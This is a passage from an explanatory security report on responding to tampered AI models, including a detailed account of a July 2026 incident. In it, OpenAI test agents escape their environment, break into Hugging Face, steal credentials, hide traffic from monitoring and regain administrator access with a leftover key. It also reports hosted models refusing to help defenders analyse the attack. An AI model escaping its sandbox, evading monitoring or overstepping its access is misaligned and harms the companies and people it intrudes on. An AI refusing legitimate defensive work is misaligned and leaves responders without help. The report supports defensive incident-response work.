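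### Recovering a model from memory

If an intruder has edited the weights only in memory, the running server may have the only copy of the altered model. Restarting the server will load the clean file and destroy that evidence. The assistant may then seem to be working again until the malicious library repeats the edit. A SOC that suspects an edit in memory should disconnect the server from the network but leave it running until somebody has copied its memory.

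In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) accurately recovered 30 models from copies of main memory and GPU memory and ran them on another machine. Their method finds the software objects that describe the model's structure, then uses them to work out which parts of GPU memory contain which weights.

They also tested, on models that recognise traffic signs, whether recovering a model's weights helps to find backdoors. A method that examined the recovered weights found the backdoor in every poisoned model, with a few false positives, in about an hour and a half per model. A method that could only send the models test images took between 41 and 58 hours and found none.

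The largest of the 30 models had about 94 million weights, so a 70-billion-weight language model is roughly 745 times as large. Recovering one of these 30 models and getting it running took up to six hours. The method also assumes that the model runs on standard software such as PyTorch. *Memory Forensics on ML Processes* shows how to recover PyTorch models with an add-on for Volatility, a forensic tool that SOC investigators may already use, but its example is a small image model.

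Dehghantanha and Homayoun are more pessimistic. They describe recovery from GPU memory as "largely aspirational" with current tools and say it usually requires equipment or software installed before the incident. They are mainly concerned with traces of individual requests, which the next request may overwrite. The weights stay in memory while the model is running, so an investigator has more time to copy them.

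They recommend collecting the evidence that disappears soonest first, starting with GPU memory. The full text that the model received comes second and is usually lost unless the application logged it. Network traffic, the server's main memory and the stored logs follow. The model files come near the end because they change slowly. A SOC that starts by copying a 140-gigabyte file from disk may lose more useful evidence in the meantime.

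A hash of the weights recovered from memory often won't match the hash of the signed file, because servers rearrange weights when they load them, convert them to another precision or divide them among several GPUs. The machine learning team can instead load the signed file on a clean server with the same hardware and software, then compare the weights in the two servers' memory.

### Who signs models and who sees a failed check

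Signing was rare on Hugging Face a few years ago. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model collections, or 0.21 per cent. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders could not easily check the signatures, and the researchers had to rely on the website's own label for valid ones.

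Some large publishers now sign whole models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the signatures on its Granite models. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF specification, says Google's model hub, Kaggle, is also adopting it.

These examples show who signs models, but no public survey seems to have measured how many customers check the signatures. In DigiCert's *The State of Software Supply Chain Security 2026*, no more than 17 per cent of respondents said they always sign container images, the packages in which companies commonly distribute software. DigiCert sells signing products, so it has an interest in highlighting low figures. Still, container signing is older than model signing, so the share of companies that consistently verify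 their models is probably no higher.

The SOC may not learn of a failed check either. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. The tool verifies a model before the application that uses it starts, and blocks the application from starting if the check fails. This protects users from the altered model, but Sigstore does not describe an alert to the security team.

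The engineer on call may therefore see only that the assistant won't start. The tool checks only applications with a particular label, so the quickest way to restore service is to remove the label and restart the application. The SOC needs one rule for failed checks and another for applications that start without a label they used to have. Sigstore introduced the tool as early-stage software, so a company should test that the check works before writing rules that depend on it.

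Some checks will fail for harmless reasons. IBM tells users to make sure they have downloaded all the weight files and that nobody has added, removed or changed anything in the folder. If the insurer loads models 300 times a month and 1 per cent of the checks fail for harmless reasons, the SOC gets three false alarms a month. The analyst can check which file failed, download a new copy and see which account last wrote to the old one. A missing file probably means an interrupted download. A complete weight file with the wrong hash, written by an account other than the deployment pipeline's, is grounds for declaring an incident.

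Customers can also leave the check to the hub that distributes the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes hubs that verify signatures and display the result on the model's page. This is convenient, but the customer has to trust the hub's systems, and hubs can be hacked, as Hugging Face was in July 2026. A customer who checks the developer's signature directly can detect an altered file even if an intruder controls the model's page.

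## How Hugging Face checked for tampering after the July 2026 intrusion

After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face had to find out whether the intruders, which were AI agents, had altered anything it hosts or publishes. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model when agents running on these models escaped the test environment and searched for the answers to the test. The campaign lasted from 9 to 13 July, and the agents spent about two and a half days of it inside Hugging Face's systems, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

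The agents gained administrator rights on production servers and permission to change some of the company's source code. They seem to have been looking only for the test answers, but anyone who downloads models from Hugging Face needs to know what else they did with that access.

### "Verified clean" and "no evidence of tampering"

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the site. It described the company's own container images and published packages as "verified clean".

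The finding about images and packages is stronger. They matched their expected digests (hashes), according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of a longer account that Hugging Face released on 27 July. If the agents could not alter the recorded digests, the match proves that the files are unchanged, whether or not anyone noticed what the agents did.

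Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models. How much weight that finding deserves depends on which records the investigators had, how far back they looked and whether they would have recognised tampering. Hugging Face doesn't explain in its disclosure how it examined the models, and neither noze nor Dubach mentions a comparison with earlier hashes.

The difference makes sense because Hugging Face builds its own images and packages and knows what they should contain, while users upload the models and can replace them at any time. New weights in a user's collection could be an update or an attack, and often only the owner can tell which. Signed changes would help, but hardly any collections had them when researchers counted a few years ago.

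Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. A hub with 10 petabytes of models and 100 servers that each hash 2 gigabytes a second could hash everything in about 14 hours. It would still need a trusted list of earlier hashes to compare with the new ones, and someone to confirm which changes since then were legitimate.

SANS, a security training organisation, drew up questions for other companies after Hugging Face briefed security leaders on the incident. One question was whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its artifacts (the files it builds or distributes), or could only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. Hugging Face apparently had proof for the files it built but not for the models it hosted.

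A customer can sometimes prove that a model's files are unchanged even when the hub cannot. Suppose the insurer approved a model in June and recorded the hashes of its files. If it downloads the same version in August and the hashes match, the files have not changed since June. If the insurer first downloaded the model on 12 July, it has no earlier record, so it would have to check the developer's signature or compare the files with a copy from another source.

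### How later accounts narrowed the findings

The first disclosure left open whether the agents had reached customers' data. Hugging Face's fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reported that they had. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to the test, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected".

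Dubach points out that the detailed findings have limits, although that wording sounds more definite than "no evidence of tampering". Hugging Face found no database write from the nodes (servers) it examined, but this finding doesn't cover other nodes. It also found no unauthorised package that had shipped, even though the agents had permission to write. On 30 July the company also became less definite about whether the five datasets contained answers. Dubach recommends stating separately what an intruder accessed, what it modified and what was published as a result.

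According to noze, the review of the source code found no unauthorised commits (recorded changes), branches (separate lines of work) or changes to automated workflows. But OpenAI says that on 13 July its agents modified a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change, and triggered an automated workflow that contacted an outside address. The branch disappeared without being merged or released. Dubach's statement that no unauthorised change shipped is consistent with both accounts.

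An analyst who compared only the released code with the approved version would have found no difference. To learn that an intruder had run something on the build system, she would have needed the log of workflow runs and a record of deleted branches. She would also have had to check the build system itself, because a compromised system could add malicious code to the next package before anyone computed its digest.

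HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes another unresolved change. The security company examined two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen data. Among 510 files it retrieved, it found signs of a change to a container image "whose purpose we can't determine". HiddenLayer doesn't say whose image it was. The image may have had nothing to do with Hugging Face's releases, since OpenAI reports that the agents also uploaded images to an account at another company. Hugging Face's digest check covers only the images it published.

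OpenAI had a similar problem with its own images. The agents got one of its internal package stores to keep their image under a trusted image's name. OpenAI confirmed the substitution, which resembles a model swap, but found no evidence that any other workload had fetched the substitute. A system that requested the trusted image by its digest instead of its name would have rejected the substitute.

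### Changes made with a user's own token

On 10 July the agents found 14 working access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset. All 14 gave write access to the site. An intruder who uses such a token to replace a model file doesn't have to break into Hugging Face's own systems first, and the change appears under the owner's name.

The agents wrote to public parts of the site. OpenAI describes them copying private data into public datasets, though it doesn't identify the owner of every dataset. Nobody reports that the agents altered a user's model. To check, Hugging Face could list every change made with the 14 tokens and ask the owners to confirm each one, which is far more practical than asking every user about every model.

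A review that covered only 9 to 13 July would also have missed any changes OpenAI's agents made in May. On 26 May, during unrelated research, OpenAI's agents used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository and a small application that relayed web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

Other people could also have taken advantage of the intrusion by copying credentials that the agents exposed. HiddenLayer found that the agents left working credentials in public repositories, including a cloud credential that stayed valid for roughly three to four hours after they posted it. A reconstruction of the agents' actions would not include what anyone else did with these credentials, so investigators also have to search the logs for every use of each one. No account reports that anyone else used them.

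### What 17,600 recovered actions can show

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. While stopping the intrusion, the company retrieved logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, and many of the details came from these logs. It matched them with its own records from the servers that process datasets. Few victims get to read an intruder's logs, so most would have a less complete account.

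Even with those logs, a simple search could be misleading, because the agents had split much of their traffic into pieces and encrypted it. According to noze, a plain scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the investigators found the rest after working out the encryption key. If they had stopped at the first scan, they could have truthfully reported no evidence that the agents had taken the other three-quarters.

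HiddenLayer's files cover less than nine hours of the campaign and contain no trace of how the agents first broke into Hugging Face, although both companies agree that the break-in happened. HiddenLayer therefore warns against treating this gap as evidence that no break-in occurred.

The agents also produced misleading evidence. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the logs contained thousands of lines of incoherent text, and that code from the hacking test closely resembled rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. A responder might therefore find apparent malware that never did anything, or dismiss a real rootkit as test code.

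OpenAI's investigation gives some independent support to the reconstruction. When its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that it had already replaced two. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name and the same outside storage account. OpenAI had started from the agents and Hugging Face from the break-in, and their findings matched. This is good evidence of who broke in, but it cannot establish that nobody altered any of the hosted models.

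### Alerts that did not wake anyone

Hugging Face credits AI with detecting the intrusion. A language model sorts its security alerts, and the company says that connecting several of them revealed the attack. Later accounts are more critical. According to noze, several systems, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority. SANS adds that the alerts had the wrong severity and that nobody on call was paged over the weekend.

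The length of the intrusion made checking for tampering more work, because investigators had more possible changes to rule out. The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was about 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut their access.

New detection rules might not have helped much. Elastic says its existing rules already cover the kinds of behaviour seen at each stage, although it sells those rules and did its analysis after the intrusion. The harder problem was deciding when several weak alerts justified a phone call.

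One solution is to count alerts per server or account. Suppose the insurer's SIEM produces 300 low-severity alerts on an ordinary weekend, scattered at random over 1,000 servers and accounts. If the SIEM pages an analyst whenever one of them reaches four alerts, chance alone will cause a page about once every four weekends. An intruder working at machine speed on a few servers would probably set off four alerts on one of them quickly. In practice, alerts tend to cluster on a few noisy servers, so the insurer would have to measure its own false alarm rate before choosing a threshold.

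Another option is to plant decoy credentials, which are fake passwords and keys left where an intruder is likely to find them. The Hugging Face team told SANS it should have had some. No legitimate program should use them, so a single use justifies waking someone. Decoys may work particularly well against AI agents, which tend to try everything they find, though an agent could learn to be more selective.

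After the incident, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This fixes the weekend gap only if its systems can also detect when several minor signals together amount to a serious one.

OpenAI was slower to understand its own alerts. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan for open services from inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and saw that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day.

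OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response. Willison notes that OpenAI discovered its part in the intrusion only when it contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then.

### Rebuilding servers and replacing credentials

According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because responders could not distinguish the test code from real rootkits. They replaced any system they had doubts about instead of trying to prove that every server was clean. Replacing a system can be faster than investigating it, and it removes malware that investigators have not found.

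Rebuilding servers removes an intruder only if the images are clean. The digest check therefore protected the rebuild as well as reassuring customers, since a tampered image would have let the intruder back into every rebuilt server. Rebuilding also destroys evidence unless the team first copies the disks and memory it needs.

Hugging Face can build another server from its own code, but it can't replace a user's model that way, because the hub may hold the only published copy. Restoring an older version would remove any tampering made after it, but also any legitimate updates. The owner is usually best placed to choose which version to restore.

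The company also revoked the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked. The agents had copied a key for signing identity tokens, so they could make valid tokens themselves. Cancelling individual tokens would not have stopped them from making more, so the company had to replace the signing key.

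At OpenAI, such a key survived in a readable part of the package store, where earlier agents had left it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found this signing key and used it to make themselves administrators again. A team that removes an intruder's accounts but misses one stored key may have to repeat the whole recovery.

### Hosted models that refused to help

Reading 17,600 actions by hand, at one minute each, would take one analyst about 37 eight-hour days, so Hugging Face used AI agents to build the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

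Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, using their providers' interfaces. The team had to submit the intruders' commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which treated analysing an exploit much like launching one. The guardrails could not reliably identify requests from people defending a system.

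The team switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it reported the problem to the providers. SANS is more critical, because the test that caused the intrusion ran with reduced safeguards, while the people cleaning up after it had to work around safeguards.

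The argument for special access is strong, but such access is hard to provide. An attacker can claim to be an incident responder, so a provider would have to verify companies in advance and perhaps limit what their accounts could do. A company can't count on finishing verification during an attack, so SANS advises having a model tested and ready beforehand.

Hugging Face acknowledged at the debrief that it had not examined its substitute model, GLM-5.2, for hidden behaviour before relying on it. noze calls the copy nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4, which has the form of a Hugging Face repository name, so the team may have used a file from the hub it was investigating. There is no sign that anything was wrong with the model. Still, a security team would do better to choose a model in advance, store its hash and test it on logs from an old incident where the right answers are known.

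SANS recommends that most companies rent computing capacity for this work and be able to change models easily. Renting is cheaper than buying GPUs, but a company should first confirm that the service accepts malicious code. Sending the logs to an outside service would also send the credentials in them outside the company, which Hugging Face avoided.

### Safeguards that OpenAI had switched off on purpose

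The safeguards on OpenAI's models were off because OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could hack without them, not because anyone had attacked them. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, the system prompts used in OpenAI's products, or the automatic review of risky actions.

OpenAI says these production safeguards would have flagged the behaviour. In experiments after the incident, it found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with a production system prompt and harness. It also found that the automatic reviewer, a second model that checks an agent's actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run it tested. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and it chose the runs and measured the results itself.

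The claim about the classifiers means less than it appears to, because they would have flagged the test even if the agents had followed every rule. The test asked the agents to write working exploits, so alerts would have gone off throughout, and an analyst could not have used them to tell when the approved exercise had got out of hand. The automatic reviewer is more useful here because it looks at individual actions, such as using somebody else's password on an outside website.

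OpenAI could also have monitored the agents without restraining them. A monitor that only records and alerts doesn't limit what the model can do, so the measurement remains valid. The company has since extended monitoring of models' written reasoning to its training runs and evaluations. It says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, but it could have kept this kind of safeguard on during the test.

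### A register of approved exceptions

The alert of 27 June shows what can go wrong when a safeguard is turned off with permission. Responders found that an approved test was behind the suspicious activity, but this did not establish whether the approval covered scanning the network and taking over a shared package store.

A SOC needs a register of approved exceptions, a list of every place where the company has deliberately removed or weakened a safeguard. To be useful at three in the morning, each entry should include:

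- the model, the account and the safeguards it covers
- the start and end dates
- the systems and outside addresses the model may contact
- the events that must stop the work
- the owner, and a person who can stop it at any hour

Suppose the insurer's engineers remove the guardrail from a test copy of the claims assistant for two weeks. The deletion triggers one of the Bedrock rules described earlier. The SIEM finds a matching entry and lowers the alert's priority. If one of the engineers also deletes the production guardrail during those two weeks, the account does not match the entry and the alert keeps its normal priority. If the test copy contacts an address that is not in its entry, the SIEM raises a new alert, even though the guardrail's removal was authorised.

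The end date helps the team find exceptions that people forgot to close. If the insurer approves 30 exceptions a year and one in ten stays open too long, a rule that flags expired entries would produce three alerts a year. An analyst should check each one, because an assistant without its guardrail is exposed whether an attacker removed it or an engineer forgot to put it back. As with prompt changes, the engineers who request exceptions should not be able to approve them.

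Someone also has to decide what happens when an analyst is unsure. OpenAI now expects the teams paged about a serious alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also developing tools to stop an evaluation when nobody responds. A strict rule suits tests, where a needless pause wastes some computing time. The insurer might prefer to restrict its claims assistant's tools first, since a full shutdown would interrupt customers' claims.

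OpenAI's own register could not have helped Hugging Face, whose analysts had no way of knowing that the intruders came from another company's test. SANS suggests that incident plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call and what information to request. For the company running the test, the matching precaution is to keep a security contact for any outside service its agents might reach, and to call as soon as an agent uses a credential that does not belong to the test.

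## The CoSAI incident response framework applied to a tampered model

Hugging Face had to choose an analysis model and rebuild its servers while dealing with an intrusion. Published guidance can help companies make some of these decisions in advance. One of the most detailed examples is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) released together with its guidance on model signing. The framework has no playbook for a deleted guardrail, a swapped model or altered weights, so a SOC that finds a tampered model would have to work out much of the procedure itself.

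### What the framework contains

CoSAI adapts NIST's SP 800-61 to AI and describes four phases of work: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

The framework divides duties between providers and consumers of AI. Providers, such as model developers and companies that host models for others, are responsible for safety training, standard guardrails and server security. Consumers, such as an insurer that builds an assistant on a rented model, are responsible for their prompts, their own filters and detecting incidents. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has to take on much of both sets of duties.

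Another table assigns duties within a company. An incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer carries it out, lawyers advise, and communications staff are kept informed. This table has no column for the SOC, but a separate table about playbooks assigns the SOC to implement the steps.

The CoSAI framework covers security but not content safety problems such as hateful or abusive output. A model that stops refusing harmful requests is therefore in scope if somebody tampered with it, but perhaps not if an engineer made a mistake. The team won't know the cause at the start. NIST may draw a similar line. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation at a NIST workshop in May, proposed one set of guidance for attacks on AI and another for AI misuse and malfunctions.

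### Six sample playbooks

The framework's playbooks use CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a standard machine-readable format for security procedures. A CACAO playbook is a flowchart written as structured text. An "action" step runs a command or gives a person an instruction, an "if" step follows one of two branches, and a "parallel" step starts several tasks at once. Companies can share playbooks in this format and run them with different security tools.

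CoSAI provides six samples:

- poisoned training data
- prompt injection
- false records planted in an agent's memory
- manipulated labels on documents that a model retrieves
- cloud credentials stolen through a web application flaw
- hidden triggers planted in an agent's memory or document store

The prompt injection playbook comes closest to dealing with a removed safeguard. It searches users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known malicious text. If it finds any in the configuration, it takes the agent offline and alerts the SOC. This search could catch a crudely rewritten system prompt but would miss a deleted sentence, and the playbook has no step for restoring the approved prompt. For a deleted guardrail, the investigation guide that comes with Elastic's Bedrock rule is more useful than any of the six playbooks.

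The data poisoning playbook scans a training dataset, has a person review the results and then stops, even if the reviewer confirms the poisoning. It would not help with weights that somebody edited directly.

The playbooks are less ready for use than CoSAI (2025) claimed when it described them as "immediately usable" by security teams. Only the data poisoning playbook contains a command for a computer to run. The other five use a "decision" step that is missing from the framework's own list of CACAO steps, so software that enforces the standard may reject them. Only two of the six playbooks alert a SOC, and the others that send alerts notify specialist teams, which many companies don't have.

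The case studies have a similar limitation. Four of the five summarise research on attacks against AI systems. The fifth is the 2019 data theft at Capital One, which began with a misconfigured firewall and did not involve AI. It is still relevant to a SOC because the bank had logs of the intrusion but learned about it from an outsider.

### Preparing for a model that stops refusing

A hypothetical incident shows how much the framework would help a team. An insurer runs its claims assistant on three of its own servers. Each holds in GPU memory a copy of the same 140-gigabyte model, which the insurer fine-tuned from an open-weight original. The approved version refuses 98 per cent of the insurer's 200 canary prompts.

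On Sunday, an intruder replaces the weight files in the insurer's model store. At 10:00 on Monday, server 3 restarts for maintenance and loads the altered files. The model on that server now refuses only 10 per cent of the canary prompts. Servers 1 and 2 have not restarted, so they still run the approved weights. The daily test at 07:00 on Tuesday spreads its prompts evenly across the servers and gets 137 refusals instead of about 196.

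For the preparation phase, CoSAI recommends an inventory of models and their owners, written decision thresholds, secure backups and regular tests of restoring from them. The insurer also needs a record of what it approved. This should include hashes of the weights, the tokenizer, the prompt template and any adapters, along with the model's usual answer to each canary prompt.

The insurer also needs a plan for working without the assistant. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation for the investment firm In-Q-Tel, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service. Finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, and the plan covers what to do with the system in the meantime. The insurer might have its handlers draft letters by hand, or switch to a smaller approved model that cannot send email.

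### Finding the altered server

CoSAI lists 12 kinds of information to log, including the user, the prompt, the answer and the model's name and version. The name and version, which CoSAI says can help reveal a model swap, would not help here because the altered files have the same name as the approved ones. The insurer would need to log a hash of the weights each time a server loads them and record which server produced each answer.

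A different signal might have alerted the SOC on Monday. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), from an open community that works on software security, recommends alerting the SOC to a sudden increase in blocked outputs. If the insurer's output guardrail is still working, it will block more answers once server 3 stops refusing.

OWASP says an increase in blocked answers can indicate prompt injection, so an analyst might spend hours reading users' messages. She can distinguish injection from altered weights by grouping the blocked answers by user, document and server. An injection attack will probably involve a few users or documents, while altered weights affect many unrelated users whose requests went to the same server.

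After the canary alert, the analyst sends the test prompts to each server separately. Servers 1 and 2 behave normally, but server 3 refuses about 20 of the 200 prompts. Since all three have the same system prompt and guardrail, she compares the hashes of server 3's model files with the approved ones and finds that the weights don't match. OWASP sensibly lists hash mismatches as possible signs of both AI tampering and an ordinary intrusion, since the team has to investigate both the model and the account that changed it.

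CoSAI's incident categories don't quite fit this case. "Backdoor attacks" comes close, but this model accepts harmful requests without a trigger. "Unauthorized access" describes how the intruder got in, not what happened to the model. The analyst could record both categories so that somebody looks at both the intrusion and the tampering.

The cause may be innocent. In-Q-Tel examined 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95 per cent were unintentional, according to Brennen. This is only a rough guide to a case like the insurer's, since the sample predates the widespread use of language models, but an engineer could easily have uploaded the wrong file. Microsoft advises teams not to wait for certainty about the cause before acting, and the first steps are much the same whether the change was accidental or deliberate.

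### Containment before any restart

The obvious fix is to restart the assistant, but in this case it would make things worse. Servers 1 and 2 would load the altered files from the store, and so would any extra server that started automatically to meet demand. CoSAI's framework has no warning about this. The insurer's own playbook could begin as follows:

1. Send users' requests only to servers 1 and 2, and leave server 3 running.
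2. Disable the assistant's email and payment tools.
3. Block restarts, and stop any server from loading files from the model store.
4. Copy server 3's GPU memory and main memory, its launch settings and its list of loaded packages.
5. Copy the altered files and the store's access logs.
6. Hash every copy and record who has handled it.

Servers 1 and 2 passed the canary test, but the intruder may have changed something the test doesn't cover. If the insurer cannot accept that risk, it should switch to its containment plan.

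CoSAI tells teams to make forensic copies before containment and includes "model weight copies" among the evidence. If a team followed that order literally, the altered model would keep answering users while the team made the copies. Copying 140 gigabytes at 1 gigabyte a second takes more than two minutes, and finding someone who knows how to copy GPU memory could take hours. Redirecting users takes seconds and leaves the altered weights in memory, so the team should do that before copying.

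The framework doesn't say whether to copy the weights from disk or from memory. The team needs both copies, since they may differ. CoSAI suggests replacing a compromised model immediately with a safe snapshot. On server 3, this would overwrite the weights in memory before anyone had copied them, so the snapshot should go onto a different server.

Some of CoSAI's other containment advice is for different attacks. For a basic language model, CoSAI suggests lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. This would not restore the altered model's refusals. If the model's most likely response to a harmful request is to comply, a lower temperature would make it comply more consistently.

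OWASP covers the preservation of evidence mainly under post-incident activity, but recovery may have destroyed some of the evidence by then. Brennen says companies should decide in advance how to handle evidence and whether to watch an intruder for a while ("surveillance") or cut off their access at once ("interdiction"). An insurer with customers' medical files on the same network would probably cut off access.

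### Who may take the model offline

CoSAI and OWASP differ on who is responsible for taking a model offline. CoSAI makes the incident commander accountable. OWASP has a model governance lead decide whether to roll the model back or shut it down, but its table of duties makes an engineering lead accountable for rollback. The insurer has to choose one person to make the decision on each shift and name a deputy.

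The choice matters because time may be short. In OWASP's example response targets, a team starts to contain a critical incident within 15 minutes, removes the cause within four hours and restores the service within eight hours. If the analyst takes five minutes to repeat the canary test, she has ten minutes left to reach the decision-maker, who should also consult the lawyers, according to CoSAI's table.

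The insurer could give the SOC limited authority in advance. The analyst could then redirect users away from a single server and disable the assistant's tools without approval, because both steps are easy to undo. Shutting down the whole assistant would still need the incident commander's approval. OWASP also advises checking whether important business processes depend on a model before taking it offline. The insurer can check this during preparation.

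OWASP's four-hour target for removing the cause looks optimistic, since Brennen estimates that understanding the cause can take weeks. Within four hours, the team could replace the files and lock the account that changed them, but it might not yet know how the intruder gained access to the account.

### Choosing a version to trust

CoSAI tells teams to roll back to "secure versions" but doesn't say how to tell which versions are secure. The latest backup, from Monday night, is a poor choice here because it contains the files the intruder planted on Sunday.

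OWASP gives more help. It recommends recomputing the checksums and verifying the signatures of the weights, tokenizers and adapters, then comparing them with signed baselines. If no baseline exists, it recommends a full review of the model's configuration and software dependencies.

Even a matching checksum may be misleading. If the intruder used the deployment pipeline's account, and the pipeline automatically adds each new file's hash to the approved list, the altered files would have approved hashes. The insurer therefore needs a record that the pipeline cannot change, such as a signature made with a separate key. It should choose a version that it signed before the earliest evidence of the intruder and that passed its tests at the time.

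If the insurer has no trustworthy copy of its fine-tuned version, it can download the developer's signed original and repeat the fine-tuning with training data it has checked. OWASP's other options include retiring the model, retraining it, and running it in isolation for limited purposes. In September 2026, CoSAI introduced a maturity model for verifying the integrity of model files. One of its examples is a team that puts an unsigned model into service without any check that could have rejected it.

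The team should load the chosen version on a rebuilt server, since the intruder may also have changed the software on server 3.

### Tests before returning to service

CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, having a red team (people who play the attacker) test the system, and restoring service in stages with management's approval. It also calls for checking performance, safety and fairness, but the insurer has to decide what counts as a pass. OWASP adds a full audit of the model's behaviour, including its resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection.

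The insurer's most important test is the one that revealed the problem. The team should send the 200 canary prompts to every server, once through the guardrail and once directly to the model. The results for each prompt should match those from before the incident. The team should also test ordinary claims work, since a model that refuses everything would pass the canary test.

OWASP recommends setting a new baseline for the model's behaviour after an incident. This is reasonable if the insurer has chosen a different model. If it has restored the old model, the old baseline should still apply, and a new baseline could hide a remaining fault by including it in normal behaviour.

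The insurer can then send a small share of requests to the restored server and turn the tools back on last. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, similarly advises restoring features gradually, with stronger approvals and monitoring. It also recommends logging changes to guardrails, model versions and system prompts, which would help with several of the incidents that CoSAI's playbooks do not cover.

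### Reviewing the answers already given

CoSAI tells teams to identify and communicate with affected users, but its framework has no specific step for reviewing the output people received from a compromised model. OWASP is more explicit. It counts the decisions a model influenced as part of an incident's "blast radius", and it advises teams that use outside model providers to reassess every output from the period of compromise. That advice is equally sensible for a model that a company runs itself.

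At the insurer, the period began when server 3 restarted on Monday, not when the alert went off on Tuesday. Suppose the assistant answered 1,200 requests in that time, 400 of them on server 3. At two minutes each, one person could review those 400 answers in about 13 hours. If the logs don't record which server produced each answer, the team has to review all 1,200, which would take one person 40 hours.

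Reviewers should start with answers that led to a payment, an email or a disclosure of customer data. They should also check whether any other servers loaded the altered files after Sunday, including temporary servers that have since shut down.

CoSAI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. That review would be a good time for the insurer to turn its improvised steps into a playbook. A playbook written in CACAO could redirect users automatically when one server fails the canary test, but require a person to decide on any step that is harder to undo.

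### How prepared companies are

There seems to be little public data on how many companies could carry out such a response. The guidance from CoSAI, OWASP and In-Q-Tel doesn't include the share of companies that collect AI logs, have an AI playbook or have practised using one.

OWASP cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. OWASP does not say who answered the survey. The figure is also only indirect evidence, because a company can work on these risks without having a plan for a tampered model.

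Other assessments come from practitioners' experience. Brennen says that few organisations are prepared for AI failures but gives no number. Meghnagi and colleagues write that most organisations now have an inventory of their AI systems and an acceptable-use policy, but that far fewer have decided what to do if somebody compromises a system. Brennen and the Deloitte consultants work for organisations that advise on such problems, although their views are consistent with the lack of ready-made playbooks.

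Organizations have run AI incident exercises, but public accounts include little about how well the participants did. The US cybersecurity agency CISA describes two tabletop exercises hosted by Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI, in which people talked through an imaginary incident. Government and industry participants joined the exercises, which helped refine a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play about an AI failure. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool, which is a very different problem from altered weights.

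CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises as well as technical drills that measure response times. The drills would probably reveal more about a case like the insurer's, because people in a tabletop exercise can assume that the backup works and that somebody knows how to copy GPU memory. For a drill, the insurer could load an "uncensored" model on an isolated test server without telling the SOC, then time how long it takes to raise an alert, redirect traffic and restore the approved version.

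### Who has to report the incident

Most of the reporting duties that could apply to the insurer come from general privacy and cybersecurity law. CoSAI lists the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for breaches of personal data, the NIS2 directive for critical infrastructure and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for financial institutions. All 50 US states have data breach notification laws. These duties can apply to a company that only uses a model, as Meghnagi and colleagues note for NIS2 and DORA.

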